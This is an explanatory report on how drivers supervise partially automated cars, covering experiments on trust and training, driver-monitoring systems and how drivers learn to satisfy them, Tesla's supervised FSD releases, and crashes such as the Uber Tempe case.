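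The students' ratings also reflected how reliable the car was. They trusted it most in the session with one failure and least in the session with six, whether they had started with failures or successes. That suggests people can judge a system's reliability from videos alone. The students could do so because the 20 videos were a fair sample of how the car performed in that session. YouTube videos are not a fair sample of a system's performance, so viewers who relied on them would misjudge its reliability.

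Ayoub and colleagues also paused each video before the outcome and asked whether the student would like to take over. The answers did not vary significantly with the car's reliability, but they did depend on the first ten videos. Students who had started with ten failures were less often right about whether the car would need help. Only one of the 20 videos in the session with the most reliable car showed a failure, so most of these students' extra mistakes in that session were almost certainly unnecessary takeovers.

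This looks like suspicion rather than better recognition. It also shows why trust ratings can mislead, since the students said they trusted the car again while the earlier failures still affected their choices. How long this effect would last is unknown. The videos for each session took about half an hour, and every session began with a new set of ten.

The experiment has limited relevance to Level 2 because the students judged a Level 3 car and watched a screen rather than driving. They may also have taken a clue from the weather, since the failures occurred in bad conditions such as fog or snow, which appeared in only three of the videos without failures.

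### Names and descriptions

Drivers also learn about a system from its name and the manufacturer's description of it. Commenting on a study of how names affect drivers' expectations, Greg Brannon of AAA told Fortune (2020) that names that overstate a system's capabilities lead drivers to overestimate what it can do. Brannon was not directly involved in the study, but was leading an effort by AAA and other groups to standardise the names of driver-assistance systems. Fortune added that systems designed to improve over time could cause further confusion.

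A brief description seems to have less effect once people see the system in action. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues put 30 people in a simulator and showed them a sentence about the car's reliability before each drive. The sentence described either the chance of success or the chance of failure, such as an "absolutely high chance" of success or an "absolutely low chance" of failure for the most reliable car. The car then drove through fog to a junction, reported whether it had detected a pedestrian, and advised the participant to brake or continue.

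Wording the sentence about the car's reliability in terms of failure rather than success made no significant difference to trust, to how quickly people responded or to how often they followed the advice. Both versions contained the same accurate information, so the experiment cannot show whether people benefit from knowing how reliable the car is.

The car's actual reliability mattered far more. Its advice was always right for one group, right 75% of the time for another, and right 50% of the time for the third. The more reliable the car, the more people trusted it and the lower they rated their own awareness of the situation. One woman in the group with perfect advice said she had virtually stopped observing the surroundings in the last few drives.

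Stewart (2026), in *Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States*, tested a description closer to a warning. Participants watched almost 16 minutes of driving footage in which software appeared to identify road signs, and were asked to report any errors. Some had read that the software was very reliable, and others that it was in early development and might still have bugs, much as a driver might read about beta software.

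The written warning that there might be errors did not make people significantly better at finding them, and it did not significantly lower their trust in the software. In all the groups, people found on average less than 15% of the seven errors, or about one each, even though they had nothing to do except look for them. Only 62 of the 213 participants remained in the analysis, and spotting a wrongly labelled sign in a video is different from noticing that a car is about to leave its lane.

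The timing of the errors did affect how many reports people made. They made an average of 23 reports when the errors were spread out, with more of them early on, and 6.5 when most of the errors came close together towards the end. The group that averaged 23 reports trusted the software less but was not significantly more accurate, so about 22 of those reports must have been false alarms or repeats. A few people who reported nearly every sign could have raised the average considerably, but the result is a real example of the hypothetical case above, in which people become more suspicious without getting better at recognising errors.

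Drivers can learn about a system's limits without losing trust in it. Ayoub and colleagues cite research by Beggiato in which trust in adaptive cruise control increased when people received a description of what it could and could not do. This may be because a limit is less alarming when a driver expects it. If so, a driver who has seen a video explaining a failure might stay calmer and keep more trust in the car when the same failure happens to them. Lower trust is therefore a poor test of whether second-hand information has worked.

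News reports may also affect trust. Li and colleagues cite research by Shi and colleagues (2021) for the view that coverage of failures can make people distrust automated driving, and they warn that distrust may lead people not to use it. We couldn't tell from either effect whether someone who does switch the system on watches it more closely after reading about a crash.

### Instruction that improves knowledge but not decisions

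Formal training is designed to improve supervision, so it should have a better chance of doing so than a few clips. Zhang and colleagues tested several kinds of training for the AAA Foundation, in two experiments with 60 people each. In one, everyone learned what the systems do, how to switch them on and off, and where they may not work. One group also answered questions and received feedback, and another also learned about driver-related problems such as distraction and excessive trust. The other experiment compared video training with training in a real car, and compared watching a demonstration with active practice.

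Every kind of training made people's knowledge more accurate. Feedback produced the largest gains in the first experiment, and training in the car produced larger gains than video in the second. Everyone then drove in a simulator and encountered situations that the systems were not designed to handle reliably.

Greater knowledge did not clearly lead to better decisions. No kind of training made people significantly better at switching the systems off when they should. Some groups reacted faster or steered more steadily in particular comparisons, but not consistently. Because everyone had some training, the experiments compared kinds of training and did not test whether training is better than none.

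There were hints that training in the car helped most in situations similar to those people had practised, while video helped across a wider range. Zhang and colleagues describe these findings as inconclusive. If the findings are correct, they would be a reason to use videos, which can show a driver many failures that no instructor could safely reproduce on a test track.

Earlier studies are divided. According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) found that information from owner's manuals did not help people decide when to take over from a Level 2 system. Koustanaï and colleagues (2012) found that drivers who practised with a collision warning in a simulator behaved more safely than those who read a manual, and also trusted the system more. Here too, drivers used a system better without trusting it less.

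### From the video to the driver's eyes

A later simulator experiment by DeGuzman provides the strongest evidence that a video can change where drivers look. It compared the same two approaches to training, this time with an attention monitoring system that reminded drivers to keep their eyes on the road. Responsibility-focused training, the approach behind the video with two failures, led drivers to take fewer long glances at a secondary task and to take over sooner when a potential conflict arose. Limitation-focused training did not have these benefits.

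The result is important because one might have expected the reminders alone to keep everyone's eyes on the road. It also suggests that learning about a few failures, rather than everything that can go wrong, may be enough if drivers can see what happens to someone who is looking at a phone.

It is unclear how far this applies to videos that owners post, because the training combines an example of failure with an explicit lesson about the driver's job, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Most public videos also lack the comparison with a distracted driver that might have made the training effective.

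Zahabi and colleagues (2020, 2021), whose research Zhang and colleagues also review, measured attention as well. Video training reduced the time women spent looking away from the road more than simulator practice did, while men benefited more from the simulator. This difference has no obvious explanation and would need to be confirmed before anyone designed training around it. Still, the research is a second indication that a video can affect where drivers look as well as their opinions.

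None of these experiments used cameras to record how people drove their own cars in the weeks after watching failure videos, but in the dashcam study, DeGuzman interviewed some participants again after four to nine weeks. Of these, 25 had used driver-assistance systems in the meantime. Three had run into a limitation, including one whose car swerved in roadworks. Eleven said they were more aware of how the systems worked and where they might fail, and four said they were more cautious. These answers may be accurate, but people who remembered the safety video may also have said what sounded responsible.

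## Why drivers who know the limits still stop watching

A driver can know where a car makes mistakes and still crash when it makes one. The driver may not be looking at the road, or may be looking but expect the car to handle the situation. Some drivers notice the error too late to correct it. Others know limits that a software update has since changed.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. An alarm helps a driver who is reading a message, but not one who is already looking at a stationary lorry and waiting for the car to brake. That driver needs to understand that the car may not brake. A driver with outdated knowledge needs to learn what the update changed.

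### Two crashes involving well-informed drivers

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang's Tesla was driving on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, when it hit a crash attenuator, a roadside cushion that absorbs the energy of a collision. Huang died after the crash. People close to him said he had complained that Autopilot steered wrongly at that same spot. If so, he knew a specific place where the system failed, which is more than most owners could learn from a manual.

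Almost two years after the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). Huang took no evasive action, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel. According to CollisionWeek (2020), the investigators considered this consistent with distraction by a portable electronic device.

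Huang was therefore most likely not looking at the road. It is harder to explain why he would look away where he had reason to expect trouble. He may have lost track of where he was, or the car may have passed the spot without trouble often enough to reassure him.

In *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (The Atlantic, 2026), Raffi Krikorian describes crashing his Model X after three years of using FSD without trouble. He used to run Uber's self-driving car division, where his team trained drivers to intervene when a test car made a mistake. He was taking his children on a familiar route through residential streets when, as the car began a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. He had a concussion, but the children were unhurt.

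Unlike Huang, Krikorian had his hands on the wheel and tried to intervene. He believes that years of smooth driving had conditioned him to monitor the car rather than steer it, and that he then had a fraction of a second to switch back to steering. If he is right, he realised too late that he needed to take over. But his memory of the crash is hazy, and he relied partly on what one of his sons saw. He acknowledges that he does not know enough to say the software caused the crash.

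These cases show that even detailed or expert knowledge does not always protect a driver, but not how often it fails or whether it reduces the risk. If 1,000 owners knew about a fault like the one Huang described and 999 of them took over in time every morning, investigators would look only at the remaining one. A single case also rarely shows why a driver who knew about a fault didn't act on that knowledge, because the explanation depends on where the driver was looking and what they expected the car to do. In an experiment, researchers can record where drivers look and ask them straight afterwards what they expected.

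### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on a test track. The 106 participants were Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. Each supervised a Volvo XC90 that drove itself almost perfectly behind another car, mostly at 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed an obstacle in the lane, either a balloon shaped like a car or a full rubbish bag. The driver then had about three seconds before reaching it.

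The 30 people in the first experiment received only brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked for the obstacle by itself. Just one started steering before the car braked. Ten others felt an impulse to brake or steer but did not act on it, and one was asleep. At some point in the drive, 11 of the 30 looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle or warn the drivers about it. The drivers had received more instruction, and the car reminded them to look at the road. Some drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

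| Instruction | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | Rubbish bag | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road | Rubbish bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Rubbish bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |

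Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. The half-hour classroom training had explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer around them. Even so, 16 of the 60 drivers who had this training crashed (27%), compared with 5 of the 16 who had only read the manual (31%).

The training may still have helped. The manual group had only 16 people, so its true crash rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 59%, and the experiments could have missed a substantial benefit. They also cannot show whether some instruction is better than almost none, because the car braked for everyone who had received only brief instructions.

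The reminders did keep drivers' eyes on the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who had reminders looked at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Holding the wheel did not noticeably help drivers avoid a crash. Nine of the 30 drivers who were also reminded to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, and at least seven of them had their hands on it in the seconds before the collision.

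Victor and colleagues conclude that the main problem was what drivers expected the car to do. The clearest evidence is from the five people in the second experiment who hit the bag, because all of them looked at the road throughout the last five seconds. One said they had been about to steer but thought the car would go around the bag.

The third experiment is less clear-cut. Six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who avoided the obstacle. A difference this large would be unlikely if glancing away were unrelated to crashing (p = 0.008 by Fisher's exact test on those counts). Looking away probably contributed to some of the crashes, but the other ten drivers who crashed did not look away during that time.

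Eleven of those 16 drivers told researchers they had realised too late that they needed to act. Across both experiments, people who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the others. Since everyone gave these ratings after the event, some may have reported high trust to explain their mistake. The setting may also have made drivers less cautious. A safety driver was on board, and two of the five people who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had deliberately chosen not to intervene.

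Halfway through that experiment, the car drifted into the next lane without issuing a warning, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not correct it. The car returned to its lane by itself after 8 to 18 seconds, so drivers who waited had some reason to believe it would correct its own mistakes. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag. All the drivers had experienced the drift, so the experiment cannot show whether it made them more careful.

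### Owners who treat the car as self-driving

Some owners say they rely on their cars in this way. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) is a survey of about 200 regular users each of Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. In *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), IIHS reports that 53% of Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. All three groups said they were more likely to do things such as eating or texting with the system on than when driving unassisted.

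The owners who gave these answers may still have understood their cars. Mueller, quoted by Torque News, said that many of them had had to take over suddenly because the automation did something unexpected, in some cases while they were doing something they were not supposed to. An owner can remember such an event and still think another is unlikely enough to risk sending a text.

Super Cruise is the hands-free system of the three, so the large gap between the systems might mean that hands-free driving encourages people to treat the car as self-driving. It might also reflect differences between the owners. Most Super Cruise users were over 50, and most Super Cruise and Autopilot users were men, whereas ProPILOT Assist had roughly equal numbers of men and women. The survey recorded what people said they were comfortable with, which may differ from what they do on the road.

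### Realising too late

A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake may leave too little time to brake themselves. In the first test-track experiment, the car began braking two seconds before it would have hit the obstacle, which at 70 km/h is 39 metres away. Hard braking from that speed, at 7 metres per second squared, takes 27 metres. A driver who waited until that point for the car to brake would have 12 metres, or 0.6 seconds, to realise that it wasn't braking and press the pedal. Steering around the obstacle would allow a little longer, if the next lane was clear.

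The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that automation had no consistent effect on how soon drivers first looked at hazards such as pedestrians. But in all three events where the hazard developed, drivers responded significantly later with the automation on than when driving themselves, and had less time left before a collision. Most had acted proactively when driving manually.

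Drivers can therefore see a hazard just as early but react to it later. Some of the delay may come from waiting for the system to respond, and some may be the time a driver in a hands-off car needs to move their hands to the wheel.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that people's minds wander when driving is monotonous, so they can lose track of the traffic and of what the car is doing even when they aren't using a phone. If the car then makes an error, even a driver who is facing the road has to understand the situation before choosing whether to brake or steer, and a sudden failure may not leave enough time for that.

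Knowledge seems to help more when drivers can see the problem coming. DeGuzman's small study *Driver Gaze Behaviour* (2019) trained 16 people to identify predictable failures, then compared their responses to failures they could and could not predict. When a failure was predictable, they changed where they looked before it happened, put their hands on the wheel sooner and took over sooner. Everyone received the training, so the study cannot show how much of this they would have done without it.

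If the accounts of his complaints are right, Huang's situation was predictable in this sense, because he could have recognized the location as a warning. But a driver has to look up before reaching the location to benefit from that warning, and someone on the way to work is less likely to do so than a participant in a study of automation failures.

### Knowledge that an update has made obsolete

Little research has tested what happens to drivers' knowledge when the software changes. Carmakers can alter a system overnight, and researchers have trouble keeping up. The cars in one month-long study of Autopilot drivers ran 12 versions of Tesla's operating software during the project. The researchers did not examine whether the updates affected drivers' behaviour, which they considered beyond the scope of their study.

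Drivers could try to find out for themselves whether an update has fixed a fault, but this is difficult if the fault is intermittent. Suppose that a car steers towards a barrier on one pass in ten. The chance of passing it ten times in a row without trouble is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

A commuter who drives past once every working day therefore has about a one in three chance of two trouble-free weeks, even if the update changed nothing. After those two weeks, the commuter might reasonably conclude that the fault was gone and stop watching for it. Ruling out a fault this frequent at the usual 95% confidence level would take 29 clean passes in a row, or almost six working weeks, and another update may arrive before then.

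Outdated knowledge is hard to distinguish from misplaced trust, because in both cases the driver looks at a barrier and expects the car to steer past it. But a driver with outdated knowledge may have judged an earlier version of the system correctly, in which case more experience with that version would not have helped.

### How cars check whether drivers are paying attention

Attention monitoring works regardless of what the driver believes about the car. It uses behaviour as a proxy for attention because it cannot detect what a driver is thinking. A torque sensor in the steering column registers small turning forces, and a capacitive sensor in the wheel registers the touch of a hand. Cameras track the driver's eyes or, less precisely, head position.

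When these sensors suggest that the driver has stopped supervising, the car gives increasingly strong warnings. Autopilot in the 2020 Model 3 first showed a silent message to apply a slight turning force to the wheel, with a small icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

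This gradual approach is less likely to startle drivers into swerving or braking hard. The lockout is for people who ignore the warnings. According to *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), many regular users find reminders only mildly annoying but dislike lockouts much more.

A torque sensor may warn an attentive driver who is resting a hand on the wheel without turning it, and may fail to warn an inattentive driver who nudges the wheel with a knee. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes monitoring how a driver interacts with the steering wheel as inadequate and points out the lack of performance standards for driver monitoring. According to its *Partial Automation Investigations*, NTSB has since examined the limits of driver monitoring in a fatal crash in Philadelphia in March 2024 that involved Ford's partial automation.

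### What Tesla drivers learned from the reminders

Mueller's team at IIHS and MIT studied how 14 people adapted to Autopilot's reminders. The drivers, 12 of them men, had never used partial automation. After an hour and a half of training, they used a 2020 Model 3 as their own car for a month. The car had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention and relied on the torque sensor.

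The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In 98% of cases, the warning stopped at the silent first stage, which lasted three seconds on average. Seventy-two warnings escalated, and 16 of these ended in a lockout. The table shows how the warnings changed over the month. Its rates are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between drivers.

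| Week | First-stage warnings per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Number of lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers were triggering 26% more first-stage warnings than in the first, but 64% fewer escalated ones. They had learned how long they could ignore the car's warnings and how to clear them. In about two thirds of cases, they nudged the steering wheel. In others, they turned a scroll wheel on it, and in 126 cases they moved the steering wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

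Drivers did not become more attentive between the first week and the fourth. Around first-stage warnings, the share of time they had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. They also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

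The study shows that warnings can change behaviour quickly, but drivers learn the behaviour the sensor measures. A driver who nudges the wheel every time the blue light flashes may look at the road only long enough to see whether the nudge worked. But a driver who looks up often, even for the wrong reason, has more chances to notice an error than one who ignores the car for half a minute. IIHS acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure.

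The results have other limitations. The researchers analysed video only from the ten seconds before and after each warning, so they may have missed periods when drivers were inattentive but did not trigger a warning. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the sharp fall in lockouts is weak evidence about drivers in general. The number of warnings is also a poor measure of how often drivers let go of the wheel, because about half occurred while the driver had at least one hand on it.

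Three of the four drivers who were locked out of Autopilot tried to switch it back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds. Some lockouts result from forgetfulness rather than defiance. One driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and "kick[ed]" the driver out.

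### How long a driver may look away

Cameras avoid some of these problems because they check where the driver is looking. UN Regulation No. 171, which dates from 2024, requires newly approved systems to monitor the driver's gaze, with head position as a fallback. Drivers may then take their hands off the wheel as long as they keep watching the road. Many older cars have systems approved under Regulation No. 79, and these systems typically check only the driver's hands. The United States applies neither regulation.

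Three drivers in the Munich simulator hit the barricade despite the limits on looking away from the road. The five-second limit for a single glance comes from Regulation No. 171, and the limit of ten seconds in any 30 comes from Euro NCAP's 2025 test protocol.

A driver can stay within both limits and still look away for almost a third of the journey. Suppose that someone looks away for 4.9 seconds twice in every 30 seconds. If a silent failure begins at a random moment and the driver has to notice it within *m* seconds, then

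share of failures noticed too late = 2 × (4.9 − *m*) ÷ 30

The driver will be late for 6% of failures with four seconds available and for 19% with two. These figures assume that the driver recognises the failure immediately on looking up, but many drivers on Volvo's test track did not.

The rules for cancelling a warning are also lenient. The UN regulation lets a driver who was warned for a single long glance away cancel the warning by looking at the road for 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels less than three metres in that time, and the driver can hardly judge whether it is responding properly to the traffic. Euro NCAP's protocol requires drivers warned for repeated glances away to look at the road for two seconds, which gives them a better chance of understanding the situation.

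Stricter limits would catch more inattentive drivers but produce more unnecessary warnings. Drivers may have good reason to look away from the road ahead, such as to check a side road or read a direction sign. If warnings for such glances become frequent, drivers may learn to cancel them as automatically as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

IIHS rates how well carmakers combine these safeguards. In its first ratings, published in March 2024, it rated 11 of the 14 systems it tested poor, two marginal, and one, Lexus' Teammate, acceptable. None earned a good rating, which requires a system to monitor both gaze and hands, escalate its warnings quickly, and slow the car and lock out a driver who does not respond. The ratings are based on the design of the safeguards and do not measure whether drivers of better-rated cars notice more errors.

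### Keeping the driver involved

Even a perfect gaze camera could not show whether a driver expects to have to act. A driver who is staring at an obstacle and waiting for the car to brake looks the same on camera as one who is about to brake. The car could warn both drivers only if it had detected the obstacle, which it often has not in a silent failure.

Victor and colleagues therefore suggest that carmakers either build automation that does not need the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. One way to make this clear is to let drivers steer along with the system. The driver can move away from a cyclist or a lorry without switching off the automation, which resumes its part of the steering afterwards. Drivers might then think of steering as something they do with the car's help.

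Other systems treat firm steering as a takeover and switch off. Drivers have to apply enough force to satisfy the torque sensor but not so much that they cancel the automation. A driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it very hard to register their hands on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. People who want to keep the system on therefore have a reason to steer as little as possible. IIHS ratings penalise systems that discourage drivers from steering.

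In Volvo's track tests, some drivers hit the obstacle even with their hands on the wheel, so steering along with the car might not help much. But those drivers only had to hold the wheel while the car steered. Someone who has just steered around a parked van may be less likely to assume that the car will handle the next obstacle alone.

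## Releasing unfinished driving software to customers who supervise it

Carmakers usually test a driver-assistance system themselves before they sell it. Since October 2020, Tesla has also given customers driving software that it described as unfinished, on condition that they watch it and correct its mistakes. During such a supervised beta release, everyone on the road depends on the customer's attention while the company improves the software. But as the software gets better, customers have less to correct and find it harder to keep watching.

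### From chosen testers to subscribers

Tesla first released the software to a small group of owners, which Musk put at about 2,000 in March 2021, according to ABC17 News' *Tesla owners warned of ‘full self-driving’ risks even before fatal crash*. Tesla told them to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel, but it does not seem to have used the cabin camera to check. Two testers had blocked their cameras at times, and one of them, having heard nothing from Tesla, concluded that the company was not using the camera yet. Musk said Tesla had withdrawn the beta from drivers who paid too little attention, but the reporters could not confirm this.

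When version 9 came out in July 2021, Musk warned of "unknown issues" and asked drivers to "please be paranoid", according to Consumer Reports' *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*.

That autumn, Tesla began admitting owners to the beta by driving score. InsideEVs' *Scary Tesla FSD Beta 10.2 Stress Test* reports that version 10.2 went to the original testers and to owners with a perfect 100, and that Tesla planned to admit those with 99 next. Owners lost points for hard braking, fast cornering, following too closely and setting off collision warnings, all of which concern manual driving. Only the penalty for getting locked out of Autopilot concerned supervision. The score therefore favoured careful drivers, who are not necessarily good at watching a car drive itself.

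In November 2022, Tesla dropped the score requirement and offered the beta to every owner in North America who had paid for it. About 400,000 customers in the United States and Canada had it by early 2023. In March 2024, Tesla replaced "Beta" with "Supervised" in the name and gave American owners of compatible cars a free month. Drivers still had to supervise the software, but many of the new users had not asked to test it.

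Tesla still releases new versions in stages. Version 15 went first to early access members in November 2026, with a wide release due in December. Cars with the older HW3 computer run a cut-down "v14.3 Lite", and Tesla has not said whether they will get version 15, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*. Customers now mostly rent the software, which costs 99 euros a month in the Netherlands, according to Infobae's *Tesla cambió el nombre de su sistema de manejo autónomo en Europa* (2026). The American price was $99 a month in 2025.

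The terms still require active supervision, although Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would let drivers text "in the next month or two". Six months later, Tesla had not done so, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management.

### What Tesla gains from customers' corrections

When a driver brakes or grabs the wheel, it can be a sign that the software made a mistake. Former employees told Reuters that hundreds of workers in a Utah office review video from customers' cars, label good and bad driving, and pass problems on to engineers. Two of them said they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second because the software had not recognised pedestrians on a crossing. Reuters did not see the clips.

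Public accounts of failures also influence this work. Four former employees said managers often started new projects after a news report or social media post. One such project, on railway crossings, followed reports of Teslas failing to stop at them. A video of a failure can therefore lead to a fix even if the drivers who watch it don't supervise their own cars any better.

The best argument for wide release is that it reveals rare errors sooner. Suppose the software makes a particular mistake once in a million kilometres. A company with 100 test cars, each driving 200 km a day, would wait about 50 days for one example. Tesla says its European customers drive more than a million kilometres a day with the system, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*. At that rate, they would encounter the mistake about once a day. If Tesla fixes it quickly,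 the software becomes safer sooner, and delaying its release leads to more deaths.

Tesla claims that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year in the United States. Some of the traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the figure meaningless because it assumes that a Tesla with FSD replaces every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

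More driving also helps only if it leads to better software. Screens in Tesla's Utah office showed the miles between driver interventions, and one former employee said the figure went "up and down like the stock market" with no consistent improvement. The employee was describing the period before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, so the account does not contradict Tesla's claims about later versions.

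Tesla could get some of the benefit without letting unfinished software steer. It has described running software in "shadow mode", in which a person drives and the company compares the driver's choices with what the software would have done. This reveals many differences without putting anyone at risk. But when the software would have taken a different path, nobody can see how traffic would have responded, so shadow mode cannot fully replace letting the software drive.

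### Failures, missed failures and crashes

The risk from the software's errors is the product of three quantities:

crashes per mile = failures per mile × share not caught × share of uncaught failures that end in a crash

An update can reduce the first while drivers' inattention raises the second. Suppose that an early version makes one dangerous error per 100 miles and drivers miss 0.1% of them. A later version makes one per 1,000 miles, but drivers have relaxed and miss 1%:

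1/100 × 0.1% = 1/100,000

1/1,000 × 1% = 1/100,000

Both versions produce one uncaught error per 100,000 miles. If one in ten of these errors leads to a crash, both versions crash once per million miles. But drivers of the later version see a tenth as many errors, so they have good reason to think it is safer.

The table varies the invented case.

| Software and driver | Miles per dangerous error | Share missed | Miles per uncaught error |
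|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Better version, same attention | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| Better version, less attention | 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| Better version, much less attention | 1,000 | 5% | 20,000 |
| Excellent version, nobody watching | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Improving the software makes driving safer whenever dangerous errors fall by a larger factor than the share that drivers miss rises. Enough improvement must eventually make driving safer, because drivers cannot miss more than 100% of the errors. In this example, once the software makes fewer than one dangerous error per 100,000 miles, it is safer with the driver asleep than the early version was with an extremely attentive driver. The dangerous period is between these two stages, when the software is good enough that drivers stop paying attention but still needs their supervision.

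Nobody outside Tesla knows how reliable version 15 is. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, cites Electrek's estimate that Tesla's claimed 25-fold improvement would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 for the previous version. If drivers missed 1% of critical errors before, they would have to miss 25% now to cancel the gain. After half an hour of almost perfect driving by their cars, 28% of the drivers on Volvo's test track hit an obstacle that the car had ignored, so a miss rate as high as 25% seems possible.

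An intervention rate is also an imperfect measure of safety because it counts only the errors that drivers catch, so the software looks safer when drivers stop watching. Inattention could not explain much of a 25-fold change, though. If drivers went from catching every error to missing a quarter of them, interventions would fall by only a quarter.

The share of dangerous errors that drivers miss can rise even when they watch as closely as ever. Suppose the early version makes 1,000 such errors in 100,000 miles. Drivers catch all 990 of the obvious ones and miss one of the ten subtle ones. The customers' corrections then help engineers remove 900 of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones. Over the same distance, drivers now face 100 errors and still miss one, so the share they miss has risen from 0.1% to 1%.

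Software trained mainly on customers' corrections could develop in this way, since a harmless error that nobody notices produces no correction. Tesla has other ways of finding errors. For example, the workers in Utah also saw clips of cars hitting animals without braking. But drivers' corrections alone would make the software's progress look better than it is.

The formula gives a rate per mile, so if twice as many people use the same version in the same way, they will have twice as many crashes of this kind. It leaves out crashes the software prevents by reacting to something the driver would have missed, so a release can cause new crashes and still reduce the total.

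### Customers and professional test drivers

Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo told Consumer Reports in 2021 that they tested their software on private tracks, with trained safety drivers, or both. Jake Fisher, who directs the magazine's car testing, said Tesla's customers were "simply paying to be test engineers". The table compares what a company can arrange for its own test drivers with what Tesla's customers get.

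| | Professional test driver | Tesla customer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The employer can check driving records, test candidates and dismiss them | Tesla used a driving score in 2021 and 2022, and now accepts any subscriber with a suitable car |
| Training | The driver can practise takeovers on a closed track | The driver gets a brief walkthrough or the release notes |
| Working time | The employer can limit shifts and schedule breaks | The driver uses the system whenever they like, including when tired |
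| Second person | A colleague can watch the software's display and the driver | The driver is often alone or has passengers to talk to |
| Review | Supervisors can go through errors and cabin video with the driver | Tesla may study the clip, but the driver rarely learns what went wrong |

The second person may matter most, because one person can watch the road while the other checks what the software has detected. A customer who wants to know whether the car has detected a cyclist has to look away from the cyclist to check the screen.

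Customers also have some advantages over test drivers. They usually know their own roads and drive for half an hour, not a whole shift. They have a reason to watch closely, because they are risking their own car and perhaps their children's lives. But they have somewhere to be and messages to answer, while a test driver is paid only to watch.

Tesla's application in Europe relied partly on engineering drivers, who covered more than 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision caused by the software's performance, according to the company's dashboard for European regulators. By the rule of three, such a collision could still happen as often as once every 264,000 miles. That limit applies when engineers supervise the software, and customers may catch fewer errors.

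### The Uber crash in Tempe

Professional test drivers can also stop watching the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the trained operator behind the wheel, was alone in the car.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme, and she had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

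Uber had selected and trained the operator, Vasquez, but had removed or neglected safeguards that might have caught her looking away. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the cabin cameras. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and also blamed Uber's weak oversight and its failure to guard against complacency.

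The last group of drivers in the Volvo field trial spent a similar share of their Pilot Assist driving time on other activities. The crash shows that training and a wage are not enough to ensure that an operator stays attentive, though a single case cannot establish how professionals compare with customers in general. According to Consumer Reports, many companies tightened their rules after the crash, including by monitoring test drivers for distraction.

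### How updates remove failures and add new ones

Tesla can send a fix to every car within days, without anyone visiting a garage, but a new mistake reaches customers just as quickly.

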